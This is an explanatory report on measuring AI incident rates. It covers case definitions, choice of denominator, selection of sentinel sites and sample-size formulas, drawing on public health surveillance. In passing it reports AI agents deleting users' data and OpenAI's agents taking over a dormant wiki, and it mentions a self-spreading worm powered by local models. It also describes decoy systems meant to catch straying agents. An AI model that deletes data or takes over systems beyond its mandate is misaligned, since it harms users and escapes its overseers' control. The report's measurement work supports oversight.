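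Existing collections differ in how they group related incidents. Kumar and colleagues give a whole attack campaign a single record, so their percentages are shares of records, not of people affected. Paeth and colleagues suggest listing repeats as "variants" of a known incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that EU rules already require financial firms to combine related technology incidents that share a root cause. It also uses the chatbot Grok to show why totals matter for severity. Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but millions together would reach 4 or 5.

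Reviewers can decide whether two cases share a fault by checking whether the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both, a test from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026).

Teams that rely on public reports must also work out which reports describe the same event. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) merged groups of social media posts about the same product and type of action, such as Claude deleting data, if they appeared within 60 days of each other and used similar enough language. This could count two people's separate losses as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) keeps doubtful pairs apart, because merging two incidents by mistake erases one of them, while missing a match only leaves a duplicate. Sentinel sites can largely avoid the problem by giving each run an identifier.

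### The SORT form

A case definition covers only the top of the fraction. Mengesha and colleagues propose a form called SORT that specifies both parts:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm to count.
- **Timeframe:** the period to count it over.

In the file example, the rate is calculated each quarter (timeframe) from agent runs at the sentinel sites (subject) in which the agent could delete files and had an instruction not to (opportunity). It is the share of those runs that met the case definition (risk event). Runs in which the agent could only read files are excluded because they would lower the rate without providing evidence of how safe the agent was.

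The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 is direct measurement, such as compulsory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, Tier 3 uses a range given by experts, and Tier 4 means declining to estimate. The weakest estimate determines the confidence of the whole result. The two trends lead to one of four labels:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
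|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is too uncertain, the question is unclassifiable. The labels don't describe the amount of harm, so "Mitigating" can apply while total harm grows.

### The self-harm example, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues' main example does this for harmful chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm, which they had searched for in the AI Incident Database. The exposure is the number of conversations in which US users sought support on these subjects. They found no direct count of either the responses or the conversations, so they built Tier 2 estimates.

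| Figure | How they got it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| US weekly chatbot users: 34 million in January 2024, 243 million in December 2025 | ChatGPT's weekly users × 18% in the US ÷ ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic | Web traffic reflects user numbers, the US share is constant, and missing months fall on a straight line |
| Exposure: about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025 | 0.15% of those users each week | Users of other chatbots resemble ChatGPT's, and each affected user has one such conversation a week |
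| Undesired responses: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's test results | Tests reflect ordinary use, and other companies improved equally at the same time |
| Harm: about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 | Exposure × undesired share, month by month | All of the above |

The rates follow directly:

2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 0.60

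2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million = 0.33

Harm rose by about two-thirds, but exposure tripled, so the rate fell by almost half.

The 0.15 percent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and is an initial estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every other company and as far back as January 2024. They acknowledge that this could hide differences, for example at companion apps popular with teenagers, and that Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini.

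If the true share were twice as high at every company, both totals would double and the rate would stay the same. A difference between companies would matter more, because ChatGPT fell from roughly 75 to 60 percent of web traffic. If the true share were twice as high only at other companies, estimated exposure would be 25 percent higher at the start and 40 percent higher at the end.

The rate depends entirely on the undesired shares, so its fall largely reflects OpenAI's test results. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If undesired responses were a tenth as common in ordinary conversations as in the tests, the 2.4 million would be 240,000. An undesired response also doesn't necessarily injure anyone, so many of these conversations would not be AI incidents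 in the sense used here.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The assumed shares imply that undesired responses fell by 87 percent between GPT-4o and the October version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the two models' responses for OpenAI found a drop of 52 percent. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed. A smaller improvement would still lower the 2025 rate, but by less.

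Other companies' results may differ. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of single messages involving clear risk but in only 56 percent of longer test conversations. Its successor, Opus 4.5, reached 86 percent in the longer conversations. Anthropic didn't report a share of users with these scores, so the scores can't replace OpenAI's figures in the calculation.

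Mengesha and colleagues tried to account for uncertainty with a simulation. They assumed each harm total could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, drew random values within those ranges, and labelled each draw. By their formulas, about 82 percent of draws are Mitigating. A final adjustment shifts weight to Unclassifiable when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend, which leaves 58.6 percent for Mitigating, 31.6 percent for Unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for Escalating.

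The result suggests that the rate probably fell, if OpenAI's tests are a fair guide to the whole market. But the 58.6 percent is not the probability that chatbots became safer, because the error factors were rough guesses and the simulation drew harm and exposure independently, even though the harm totals came from the exposure totals.

### Choosing what to divide by

The choice of unit can change how two problems compare. In OpenAI's figures, signs of suicidal planning and of emotional reliance on ChatGPT each appeared among 0.15 percent of weekly users, but suicidal signs appeared in 0.05 percent of messages and signs of emotional reliance in 0.03 percent. Part of the gap between the message rates may come from the definitions, because the message figure for suicide included implicit signs and the user figure did not.

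The choice can reverse a trend. In this example with invented numbers, a company's coding agents take on longer tasks in the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Cases per unit, Year 1 | Cases per unit, Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 100 | 240 | | | |
| Users | 10,000 | 12,000 | 10 per 1,000 | 20 per 1,000 | +100% |
| Agent runs | 1 million | 2 million | 10 per 100,000 | 12 per 100,000 | +20% |
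| Hours of agent work | 100,000 | 400,000 | 10 per 10,000 | 6 per 10,000 | −40% |
| Tool calls | 20 million | 100 million | 5 per million | 2.4 per million | −52% |

All four rates are correct. A user was twice as likely to lose files, yet each tool call was about half as likely to cause a loss. Users are the right unit for someone asking about personal risk, and hours suit a manager comparing agents with human staff. Tool calls can help engineers, but an agent that splits the same job into more steps would look safer without being safer. For most sentinel sites, runs are the best starting point, because the case definition also counts runs. For a chatbot, the equivalent unit is the conversation, though one long conversation may carry more risk than twenty short ones.

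Hospitals face a similar choice. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) compares three options. Counting every model output captures all the activity, but one hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician sees. Counting every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation is closer to where AI affects care, but most record systems don't log these decisions. Patient encounters involving AI are the easiest to approximate, but counting them gives trivial and decisive uses equal weight.

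A team should choose the main unit it will divide by before seeing the results, and also publish rates using at least one other unit. If the two trends differ, readers can see that the way people use the system has changed.

### When to decline to estimate

A rough denominator can be enough to show whether a rate is rising or falling. Mengesha and colleagues found that US driverless-car crashes reported to the federal government rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, which they put halfway between 49 and 68 percent. Using either extreme instead gives a rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

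For other questions, the uncertainty is larger than any plausible trend. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, or when experts can't agree on a range. Their software does not report a trend from a database with fewer than three full matches in either period. Under that rule, the AI Incident Database could not show a trend in the self-harm example because it had only two matches for 2024.

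They also declined to classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Only a few cases were documented each year, and nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police. For AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, one data source showed breaches at these firms falling from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall was probably due to a change in which organisations supplied data, and most failed attacks went unrecorded.

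A sentinel team should withhold a rate if a site has lost the logs needed for the denominator. It can still publish the number of cases, explain why there is no rate, and list the records needed to calculate one. Entering zero instead would make a site that can't measure harm look safe. The team also shouldn't compare trends across a change in how a site finds cases unless it has measured the effect of that change.

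## Choosing the sentinel sites

A team can measure the incident rate at each of its sites accurately and still learn little about other deployments, because the sites may be safer or riskier than the rest. Choosing them takes four steps:

1. Build a sampling frame, the list of deployments that could become sites.
2. Divide the frame into strata, groups whose members probably face similar risks.
3. Choose sites within each stratum, at random if possible.
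4. Record every refusal, along with the stratum, the size of the deployment and the reason given.

Choosing sites at random within strata produces a probability sample, in which every deployment on the frame has a known chance of selection. Analysts can then estimate the total number of incidents with a margin of error. Volunteer or hand-picked sites have no known chance of selection, so a margin of error would not account for how these sites differ from the rest. They can still give early warning and show trends. US health surveillance has a long-running example of each approach.

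### A probability sample of emergency rooms

The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) estimates how many Americans go to the hospital with injuries involving consumer products such as toys and lawn mowers. *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information*, from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), explains the design. The sampling frame is a list of 4,723 hospitals with emergency departments, which the CPSC bought from the American Hospital Association. Children's hospitals form one stratum, and the other hospitals are divided into four strata by their number of emergency visits a year.

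| Stratum | Hospitals on the frame | Hospitals selected | Hospitals each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 65 | 8 | 8 |
| Small | 2,984 | 43 | 69 |
| Medium | 860 | 26 | 33 |
| Large | 528 | 12 | 44 |
| Very large | 286 | 11 | 26 |

The last column is the basic weight. An injury at a selected small hospital counts as about 69 injuries nationally, and one at a children's hospital counts as about 8. Two corrections follow:

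weight = (hospitals on frame ÷ hospitals selected) × (selected hospitals still eligible ÷ hospitals reporting) × (known visits ÷ visits estimated from the sample)

The middle term adjusts for hospitals that don't report. If three of the 12 large hospitals stopped reporting, each of the other nine would represent about 59 hospitals instead of 44. The final term adjusts the weights to match the total number of emergency visits, which CPSC knows from the hospital list. If the weighted sample gave a total 5 percent too low, the weights would rise by about 5 percent.

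In 2023, the selected hospitals recorded 6,099 injuries involving toys. Weighting these cases gave a national estimate of 184,621, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 142,012 to 227,229.

When a hospital refuses or drops out, CPSC invites the nearest one in the same stratum, then the next nearest, until one agrees. This maintains the sample size but gradually replaces randomly chosen hospitals with willing ones. By July 2026 the system had shrunk to roughly 70 hospitals, with none in 14 states, according to CPSC (2026). Weights can't show whether the missing hospitals would have reported different injuries.

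A replacement, NEISS-R, is due by the beginning of 2027 and aims for 100 hospitals across all 50 states. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reports that a slide deck told hospitals they had to take part, hospital groups objected on privacy grounds, and CPSC's acting chairman then said participation was voluntary. The agency says only a small number have declined, but it hasn't disclosed how many have joined. It also plans to work only with hospitals connected to a federal data-sharing network, so the rest have no chance of selection. An AI team would create a similar gap if it accepted only deployments that already kept good logs.

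### What volunteers can show

The US flu network relies on volunteers. CDC advises each state to recruit one regularly reporting provider per 250,000 residents (Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers, 2012, *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*). Texas had 205 providers in the 2009–2010 season, but only about half reported in most weeks.

A Swedish study tested how well volunteers follow a trend. In *Evaluation of an Internet-Based Monitoring System for Influenza-Like Illness in Sweden*, Rehn, Carnahan and colleagues (2014) compared about 2,500 people who had volunteered to file weekly online health reports with a separate group the health agency had recruited from a random sample. The volunteers were more often women, university-educated and middle-aged than the general population. In the first season, the share filing a report fell from 87 percent in the first week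 to 23 percent in the last. Yet the weekly illness rates in the two systems tracked each other fairly closely, with correlations of about 0.7 in both seasons.

The random-sample group was an imperfect benchmark because only 15 to 18 percent of the people invited had joined. Still, the result supports using volunteers to track trends, at least when the illness is common and affects most groups at about the same time. AI incidents may not follow that pattern.

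Rehn and colleagues also invited 2,511 randomly chosen people to join the volunteer system. Only 166 did, but 73 percent of them were still reporting in the final week, compared with 45 percent of the people who had signed up on their own. A panel of AI users might show the same trade-off between easy recruitment and steady participation.

### Where to put the sites

Relying on volunteers tends to leave some areas with too many sites and others with none. In *Optimizing influenza sentinel surveillance at the state level* (2009), Polgreen, Chen and colleagues looked for better locations in Iowa. They selected from 143 candidate sites to cover as many people as possible, counting a resident as covered if a site lay within 20 miles. The first site covered 15 percent of the population, and adding a second raised this to 25 percent.

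Iowa's 22 existing sites covered 56 percent of residents. Ten well-placed sites would have covered the same share, and 22 would have covered more than 75 percent, or nearly 600,000 more people. This calculation was based on distance and didn't test whether the better-placed network would have tracked flu more accurately.

Scarpino and colleagues tested that in Texas, using simulated doctors' reports and real hospital records. They placed one imaginary provider in every zip code and gave each the gaps and errors typical of real Texas providers. Starting with an empty network, a program repeatedly added whichever provider most improved the network's estimate of statewide hospitalizations for flu and unspecified pneumonia.

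The resulting networks beat random selection, selection by population density and Polgreen and colleagues' coverage method. Only two of the first ten sites were in major population centers. Flu levels in the big Texas cities moved together, so a site in San Antonio provided much of the same information as one in Austin or Dallas would. When the researchers designed networks with data from 2001 to 2007 and tested them on 2008 data, their method still did best for smaller networks. Predictions from larger networks began to worsen because the model fitted quirks of the earlier years.

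The same logic probably applies to AI. If ten companies use the same model through the same provider for similar work, monitoring the tenth will add little information. Monitoring a company that runs an older open-weight model on its own machines could add much more, even if it has far fewer users.

An AI team can't yet copy the Texas method, because it needs years of data on the outcome the network is supposed to predict. The Iowa method is easier to adapt. The team could treat a deployment as covered when a sentinel site uses the same model, access route and type of task, and then choose the sites that cover the most use. This assumes that matching deployments have similar incident rates, which the team should check once data arrive.

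The best choice of sites also depends on what the network is meant to detect. Scarpino and colleagues warn that a network optimized for seasonal flu may be poor at detecting a new strain. They cite research in Beijing that found large hospitals best for seasonal flu and smaller ones more useful for the bird flu H5N1. An AI network built to track common errors may likewise be poor at detecting new ones.

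### Building a frame for AI

There is no list of AI deployments like the one for US hospitals, so a team has to combine partial lists, such as providers' customer records and government inventories. For agents, a useful starting point is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which catalogued 177,436 tools that let agents do things such as read a database, send an email or make a payment.

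The tools come from public servers, programs that each bundle one or more tools, that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. He then removed duplicates, servers without stars and entries that a language model judged invalid, which left 19,388 servers.

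The catalogue already contains several labels that could serve as strata:

- **What the tool does:** reads information, helps with reasoning or takes action.
- **How widely it can act:** within one service or in an open setting such as a web browser.
- **What work it supports:** for example, software development or finance.
- **How much is at stake:** a score for the related occupation, from a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect others.

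A language model assigned the first three. Human experts agreed with it 81 percent of the time on what a tool does and 72 percent of the time on how widely it can act. Classification errors make the strata less useful, but they don't bias the overall estimate as long as sites are drawn at random within each stratum and keep the weight of the stratum they were drawn from.

The catalogue has no label for autonomy. As Stein explains, autonomy depends on how someone has configured the agent. One company may require approval for each action while another lets the same agent work alone all night. A team would have to ask each deployer how much autonomy it allows.

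The bigger limitation is that tool counts don't measure deployments. One payment tool may have thousands of users or none, and private tools don't appear in the data. Stein found download counts for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download doesn't prove that anyone used the tool. Software development accounts for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads, partly because developers are the most likely to install tools this way.

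The country figures are also shaky. Stein's paper puts the United States' share of downloads at about half in its results and at 57 percent in its conclusion. The location data came from a single package registry with a mostly Western user base. The catalogue is therefore more useful for finding areas that need sites than for calculating national weights.

The number of servers with payment tools, for example, grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A sampling frame built in January 2025 would have missed about 97 percent of the servers present in February 2026, which suggests that a frame for agents needs updating at least every few months.

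A surveillance team could first approach companies that publish official servers, such as PayPal, Stripe and Google. Official servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads Stein recorded. Each has a named owner, which may log the requests that agents send to the server.

Once the team has a sampling frame, it should stratify by only a few characteristics. Combining five providers, four access routes, eight sectors, three levels of autonomy and ten combinations of country and language would create 4,800 groups, most with no site. Access route and autonomy are good first choices because they affect both the likely harm and who can see it. The team can record the other characteristics and check that no large group is missing.

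### Candidate sites

Few of the places below have served as sentinel sites for AI incidents, so the table mostly reasons from the records each one holds.

| Site | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Large numbers of conversations, with a count to divide by | What users did afterwards; models that run elsewhere |
| Cloud gateways | Use of many companies' models in one place | Who the end user is and whether harm followed |
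| Firms | What an agent did and what it cost to repair | Firms with weak controls may refuse |
| Hospitals | AI output alongside the patient's record | Staff may not log when AI influenced a decision |
| Public bodies | Decisions that people can appeal, which brings errors to light | Little about private or personal use |
| Panels of transcript donors | Use across several products, with follow-up questions about harm | Few people join, and deliberate misusers won't |
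| Decoy systems | Agents that go where they have no reason to be | No count of the agents that stayed away |

Gateways pass customers' requests to models from many providers, which makes them attractive sentinel sites. But their users are unusual. In figures that Stein collected from other studies, the United States accounted for 47 percent of use on the gateway OpenRouter and 26 percent on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Programming made up 58 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, while computing and mathematical work made up 36 percent of Claude.ai's.

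Hospitals are among the few sites where reviewers could connect an AI error to an injury. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposes that hospitals using the same AI medical device share summary results, but not individual patients' records, through a voluntary registry. Several hospitals need to take part because local patients and working practices can change how well a device performs. The proposal is untested, and Coleman and Pencina worry about the cost to smaller health systems. If only large, wealthy hospitals could afford to join, the registry would miss the places with the fewest staff to catch mistakes.

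For public bodies, the team could draw sites at random from a government's inventory of its own AI systems. Appeals would be a useful source of cases, although people who don't know that AI was involved may never appeal.

Donor panels need a rule that stops donors from choosing which transcripts to share. Otherwise, people may join because something went wrong and send only that conversation. Rehn and colleagues faced a similar problem because people could sign up when they fell ill. They counted a report only if the same person had filed another in the previous three weeks. A donor panel could count only conversations that begin after the donor joins and ask for all of them, with private details removed.

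A decoy is a fake or disused-looking system that records every visit. A site like the dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, but with a watchful owner, might have revealed the agents much sooner. A decoy can give early warning that agents are straying, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because nobody knows how many agents could have found it. Its operator also has to distinguish AI agents from people and ordinary automated programs.

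### What Anthropic's pilot left out

Provider logs offer the largest samples. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot that gives some idea of what outsiders might learn from them. The company worked with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The researchers wrote questions about each conversation, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. A system called Anthropic Insights used Claude to answer the questions, then grouped similar answers. The researchers received descriptions and counts but never saw a conversation.

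Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR received results from about 250,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All the samples were from April and May 2026.

Anthropic drew the conversations at random from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, excluding Team, Enterprise and API customers. (An API lets a company build a model into its own product.) The Claude Code sample was narrower still, because it included only users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data to improve its models.

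The exclusion removes many settings that a sentinel system should monitor, such as a customer service agent built on Claude or a coding agent with access to a company's internal systems. Business use also involves different work. In Anthropic's figures for November 2025, which Stein reproduces, office and administrative tasks made up 15 percent of API use but 8 percent of Claude.ai use. Education made up 4 percent of API use and 16 percent of Claude.ai use.

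A sample of consumer conversations could therefore miss a large rise in harm:

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer conversations | 80 million | 80 million |
| Incidents in consumer conversations | 800 | 800 |
| Business agent runs | 20 million | 60 million |
| Incidents in business agent runs | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Rate in the consumer data | 10 per million | 10 per million |
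| Rate across all use | 18 per million | 27 per million |

The consumer data would show no change while the total number of incidents more than doubled. A larger consumer sample would only measure that unchanged rate more precisely.

Other features of the pilot suited its purpose of studying how people use Claude but would be a problem for incident surveillance. The system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, so a single serious incident would not show up. Anthropic plans to raise these minimums substantially to protect privacy. Anthropic also removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups in each study. Where groups described misuse, it redacted only details of how users had got around its safeguards.

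Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted. The agreements let them publish findings inconvenient for the company, although Anthropic could review their work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy. This seems reasonable for a one-off pilot, but a continuing sentinel system would need the same questions and sampling rules in every period, and a way to include consenting business customers.

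### The bias of willing, well-run sites

Organisations that agree to close monitoring probably have better records and more safety staff than those that refuse, so their incident rate may be unusually low. But good records also help reviewers find more cases. A careful firm could report ten incidents while a careless firm that had thirty reports only five, so the direction of the bias can be uncertain.

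Adding more sources doesn't help if they all miss the same people. *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance* (Scarpino, Scott and colleagues, 2020) tested how well volunteer clinics' reports, emergency room visits and Google searches predicted flu hospitalizations in 305 zip codes around Dallas and Fort Worth. Every combination of these sources gave its worst predictions for the poorest quarter of zip codes, where hospitalization rates were two to three times those in the richest quarter. Those higher rates may explain part of the gap in accuracy, because the study measured error per resident and larger numbers leave room for larger errors. Similarly, adding a second AI company's consumer chats to the first's would reveal nothing about agents inside businesses.

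Researchers can also mistake the number of sites for coverage. *Incidence estimation from sentinel surveillance data* found that Belgium's sentinel laboratories handled more tests than other laboratories and were more common in the densely populated north. In 2015, the share of the population they covered differed from their share of all laboratories by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the disease. An AI team should report coverage as a share of conversations or agent runs, because ten large firms may account for more use than a thousand small ones.

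A team that records refusals can test how much they could bias the results. Suppose it invites 100 deployments of equal size, 60 agree, and those 60 have 10 incidents per million runs. The overall rate is 10 if the other 40 have the same rate, and 18 if their rate is three times as high. Publishing both figures gives readers a better idea of the uncertainty than a confidence interval based on the 60 alone.

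The team can narrow the range by asking organisations that refuse to join a few easy questions, such as which model they use and whether a person approves each action. Offering free logging software could also bring in organisations that want to join but lack the staff. The records should mark each site that replaces a refuser, so that analysts can check whether the results depend on these replacements.

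### Oversampling risky deployments

A team may want to oversample sites where serious harm is likely, even if such deployments are rare. This is legitimate as long as the team weights the results to correct for the imbalance. NEISS similarly selects about one in eight children's hospitals, compared with one in 69 small hospitals.

In an invented example, 1,000 deployments each have 10,000 agent runs a quarter. A person approves the agent's actions in 900 of the deployments, and the agent works alone in the other 100.

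| Illustration (invented numbers) | Person approves | Agent works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments on the frame | 900 | 100 |
| Sites selected | 20 | 20 |
| Weight | 45 | 5 |
| Incidents found at the sites | 4 | 60 |
| Estimated incidents in the stratum | 180 | 300 |

The weighted estimate is 480 incidents in 10 million runs, or 48 per million. Without weights, the 64 incidents in 400,000 sampled runs would give a rate of 160 per million, more than three times as high. A simple random sample of 40 sites would have included only about four where the agent worked alone, too few to learn much about how those agents fail.

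A drawback of oversampling is that each incident in the safer stratum counts as 45, so finding one more or one fewer noticeably changes the estimated total. The number of sites needed in each stratum is a separate calculation, but every stratum should have at least one. Coleman and Pencina would concentrate monitoring on medical devices that can give different outputs for the same input and could seriously harm patients. That may be a sensible use of a small budget, but it can't produce an overall rate for medical AI, because devices outside the target group have no chance of selection.

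The weights also depend on a reliable sampling frame. If nobody knows how many agents work alone, the team can report a rate for each stratum but shouldn't combine the rates.

### Finding sites for open-weight models

Choosing sentinel sites is hardest for open-weight models, because their developers have no central log to sample. For that reason, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's RAISE Act, argues that reporting should extend along the whole deployment supply chain. It also argues that rules should consider a system's autonomy, setting and tools, because the computing power used to train a model is a poor predictor of what an agent built on it can do.

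Researchers at the University of Toronto have shown that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model might learn of an attack only from the victims.

Their argument about reporting rules also suggests where to look for sentinel sites. Cloud companies that rent out computers for open-weight models know roughly how much computing power customers use, even if they can't read the conversations. Firms that build products on the models may keep transcripts. Email services, banks and code-hosting sites receive requests from agents running on any model, but may not recognise that an agent sent them. The same incident could appear in several of these organisations' records, so they need a shared way to identify it, such as the time and a transaction number.

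Matias and Zhang add that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards. A sentinel team would face the same reluctance when recruiting, especially among small firms that adapt open-weight models and have no safety staff. The team would also be largely unable to monitor people who run a model privately at home. A donor panel could include some of them, but the team could not calculate a weight for them without a reliable count of such users, which it would not have.

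## How much to sample

Once a team knows how it will choose its sites, it has to decide how many to recruit and how many transcripts to search at each. Both numbers depend on what the team wants to find out. Seeing a type of incident once takes far fewer transcripts than measuring how often it happens, and finding a fault confined to a few deployments takes more sites rather than more transcripts from each site.

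### Seeing at least one case

Suppose an incident occurs in a share p of conversations, and a team reads n conversations chosen at random. Each has a chance of 1 − p of containing no incident, so the chance that none of them contains one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one case with confidence c, the team needs to bring that chance down to 1 − c:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For an incident in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and a confidence of 95 percent:

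n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) = 29,956, or about 30,000

An incident ten times rarer takes about ten times as many conversations. Raising the confidence to 99 percent takes about 46,000.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every case. If a detector catches 70 percent of cases, 0.7 conversations in 10,000 contain a case it would catch. Using 0.00007 in the formula instead of 0.0001 gives about 43,000 conversations.

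Virus researchers use the same formula to plan how many samples to sequence. Wohl, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance*, find that a laboratory needs 149 sequences for a 95 percent chance of seeing a variant that causes 2 percent of infections. If only 80 percent of samples produce a usable sequence, they divide the number needed by 0.8. An AI team should make the same adjustment for transcripts that are cut off or unreadable.

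The required sample size also depends on which cases reach the laboratory. In one example from Wohl and colleagues, a variant produces more virus, so its samples are more likely to test positive and to be good enough to sequence. It then makes up 2.7 percent of the available samples instead of 2 percent, and 109 sequences are enough. AI incidents could easily be under-represented instead. If people whose conversations went wrong were half as likely to share them, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would look like 1 in 20,000, and the team would need about 60,000 transcripts. Wohl and colleagues warn that even sequencing every available sample can't remove this bias.

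Measuring a rate takes much more data. The usual formula for 95 percent confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the largest error the team will accept. To measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within a quarter of its true value, the team would need about 615,000 conversations, which would contain about 61 cases. That is about 20 times as many conversations as it needs to see one case.

Wohl and colleagues reduce the weekly workload by averaging over four weeks and giving older weeks less weight. In their example, 167 sequences a week can then replace 554 collected at once. An AI team can average this way only between model updates, because averaging across an update would mix the rates of two different models.

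### Reading an empty sample

The same reasoning shows what a team can conclude if it finds nothing. The highest rate still compatible with an empty sample, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would leave the sample empty 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np = 2.996, or:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

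In Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, each research group's results came from about 250,000 conversations. If a team searched a random sample of that size for one type of incident and found none, the rate could be at most 3 in 250,000, or about 1 in 83,000. For an imaginary service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean up to 1,200 incidents a day. If the detector catches only 70 percent of cases, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 58,000. The pilot's results can't support either limit because they left out small groups of conversations.

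The limit applies to the underlying rate, not to the number of incidents in the next sample. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects the confusion between the two. If the true rate equaled the limit, the next 250,000 conversations would contain three incidents on average, with about a 35 percent chance of more than three.

The rule also covers only one type of incident. If the team looked for 20 types and found none, it can be 95 percent confident about all 20 limits at once by dividing the 5 percent chance of error equally among them. The limit for each type then becomes about 6/n, or 1 in 42,000 for this sample. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives more refined limits for this problem.

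Someone who can run the model has another way to study very rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient method than repeatedly sampling a model's answers, which takes too much computation at this scale. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure how safety training changed the probabilities a model gives to its next words. They use that change to make failures more common, then work back to the original rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. This approach could help a provider decide which failures to look for, but a sentinel team that only has transcripts can't use it. It also doesn't measure how often people using the model come to harm.

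### Why transcripts from one site count for less

All these formulas treat transcripts as independent. Transcripts from one site often aren't, because the same people may be using the same model with the same instructions and safeguards. Veterinary researchers have this problem with animals in herds. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains the standard solution, which is to multiply the sample size by a design effect:

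design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of transcripts the team reads at each site, and ρ (rho) is the intracluster correlation, the share of variation that comes from differences between sites. It ranges from 0, where a transcript's site makes no difference, to 1, where all the transcripts at a site give the same result and reading 1,000 is no better than reading one.

With 1,000 transcripts per site and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or 10.99. The required sample therefore grows from 30,000 transcripts at 30 sites to about 330,000 at 330 sites. Clustering also reduces the effective size of a sample with no incidents by the same factor. If 250,000 transcripts came from 250 sites like these, finding no incidents would only put an upper limit of about 1 in 7,600 on the rate.

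For a rare incident, even a ρ of 0.01 means that sites differ enormously. It would result, for example, if 1 percent of sites had the incident in 1 of every 100 conversations and the other sites never had it, which would keep the overall rate at 1 in 10,000. In this case the team mainly needs to include an affected site. A 95 percent chance of doing so takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 299 sites, which is close to the 330 from the design effect.

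According to Stevenson, ρ typically ranges from 0 to 0.05 for non-communicable diseases. This range is only a rough guide for AI, so a team should plan with several values and replace them with its own estimate once it has enough cases.

Variation in site size increases the required sample further. Stevenson's example is a survey of donated cook stoves in villages with an average of 75 households. With a ρ of 0.20, the survey needs 96 villages if they are all the same size, but 115 if their sizes vary as much as he assumes. AI deployments probably vary much more. If the standard deviation of the number of transcripts per site equalled the average, the design effect in the AI example would rise from 11 to 21, and the team would need about 630,000 transcripts. The team could avoid this increase by reading the same number of transcripts at every site, provided that larger deployments had a proportionally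 larger chance of selection.

### How many sites a local fault requires

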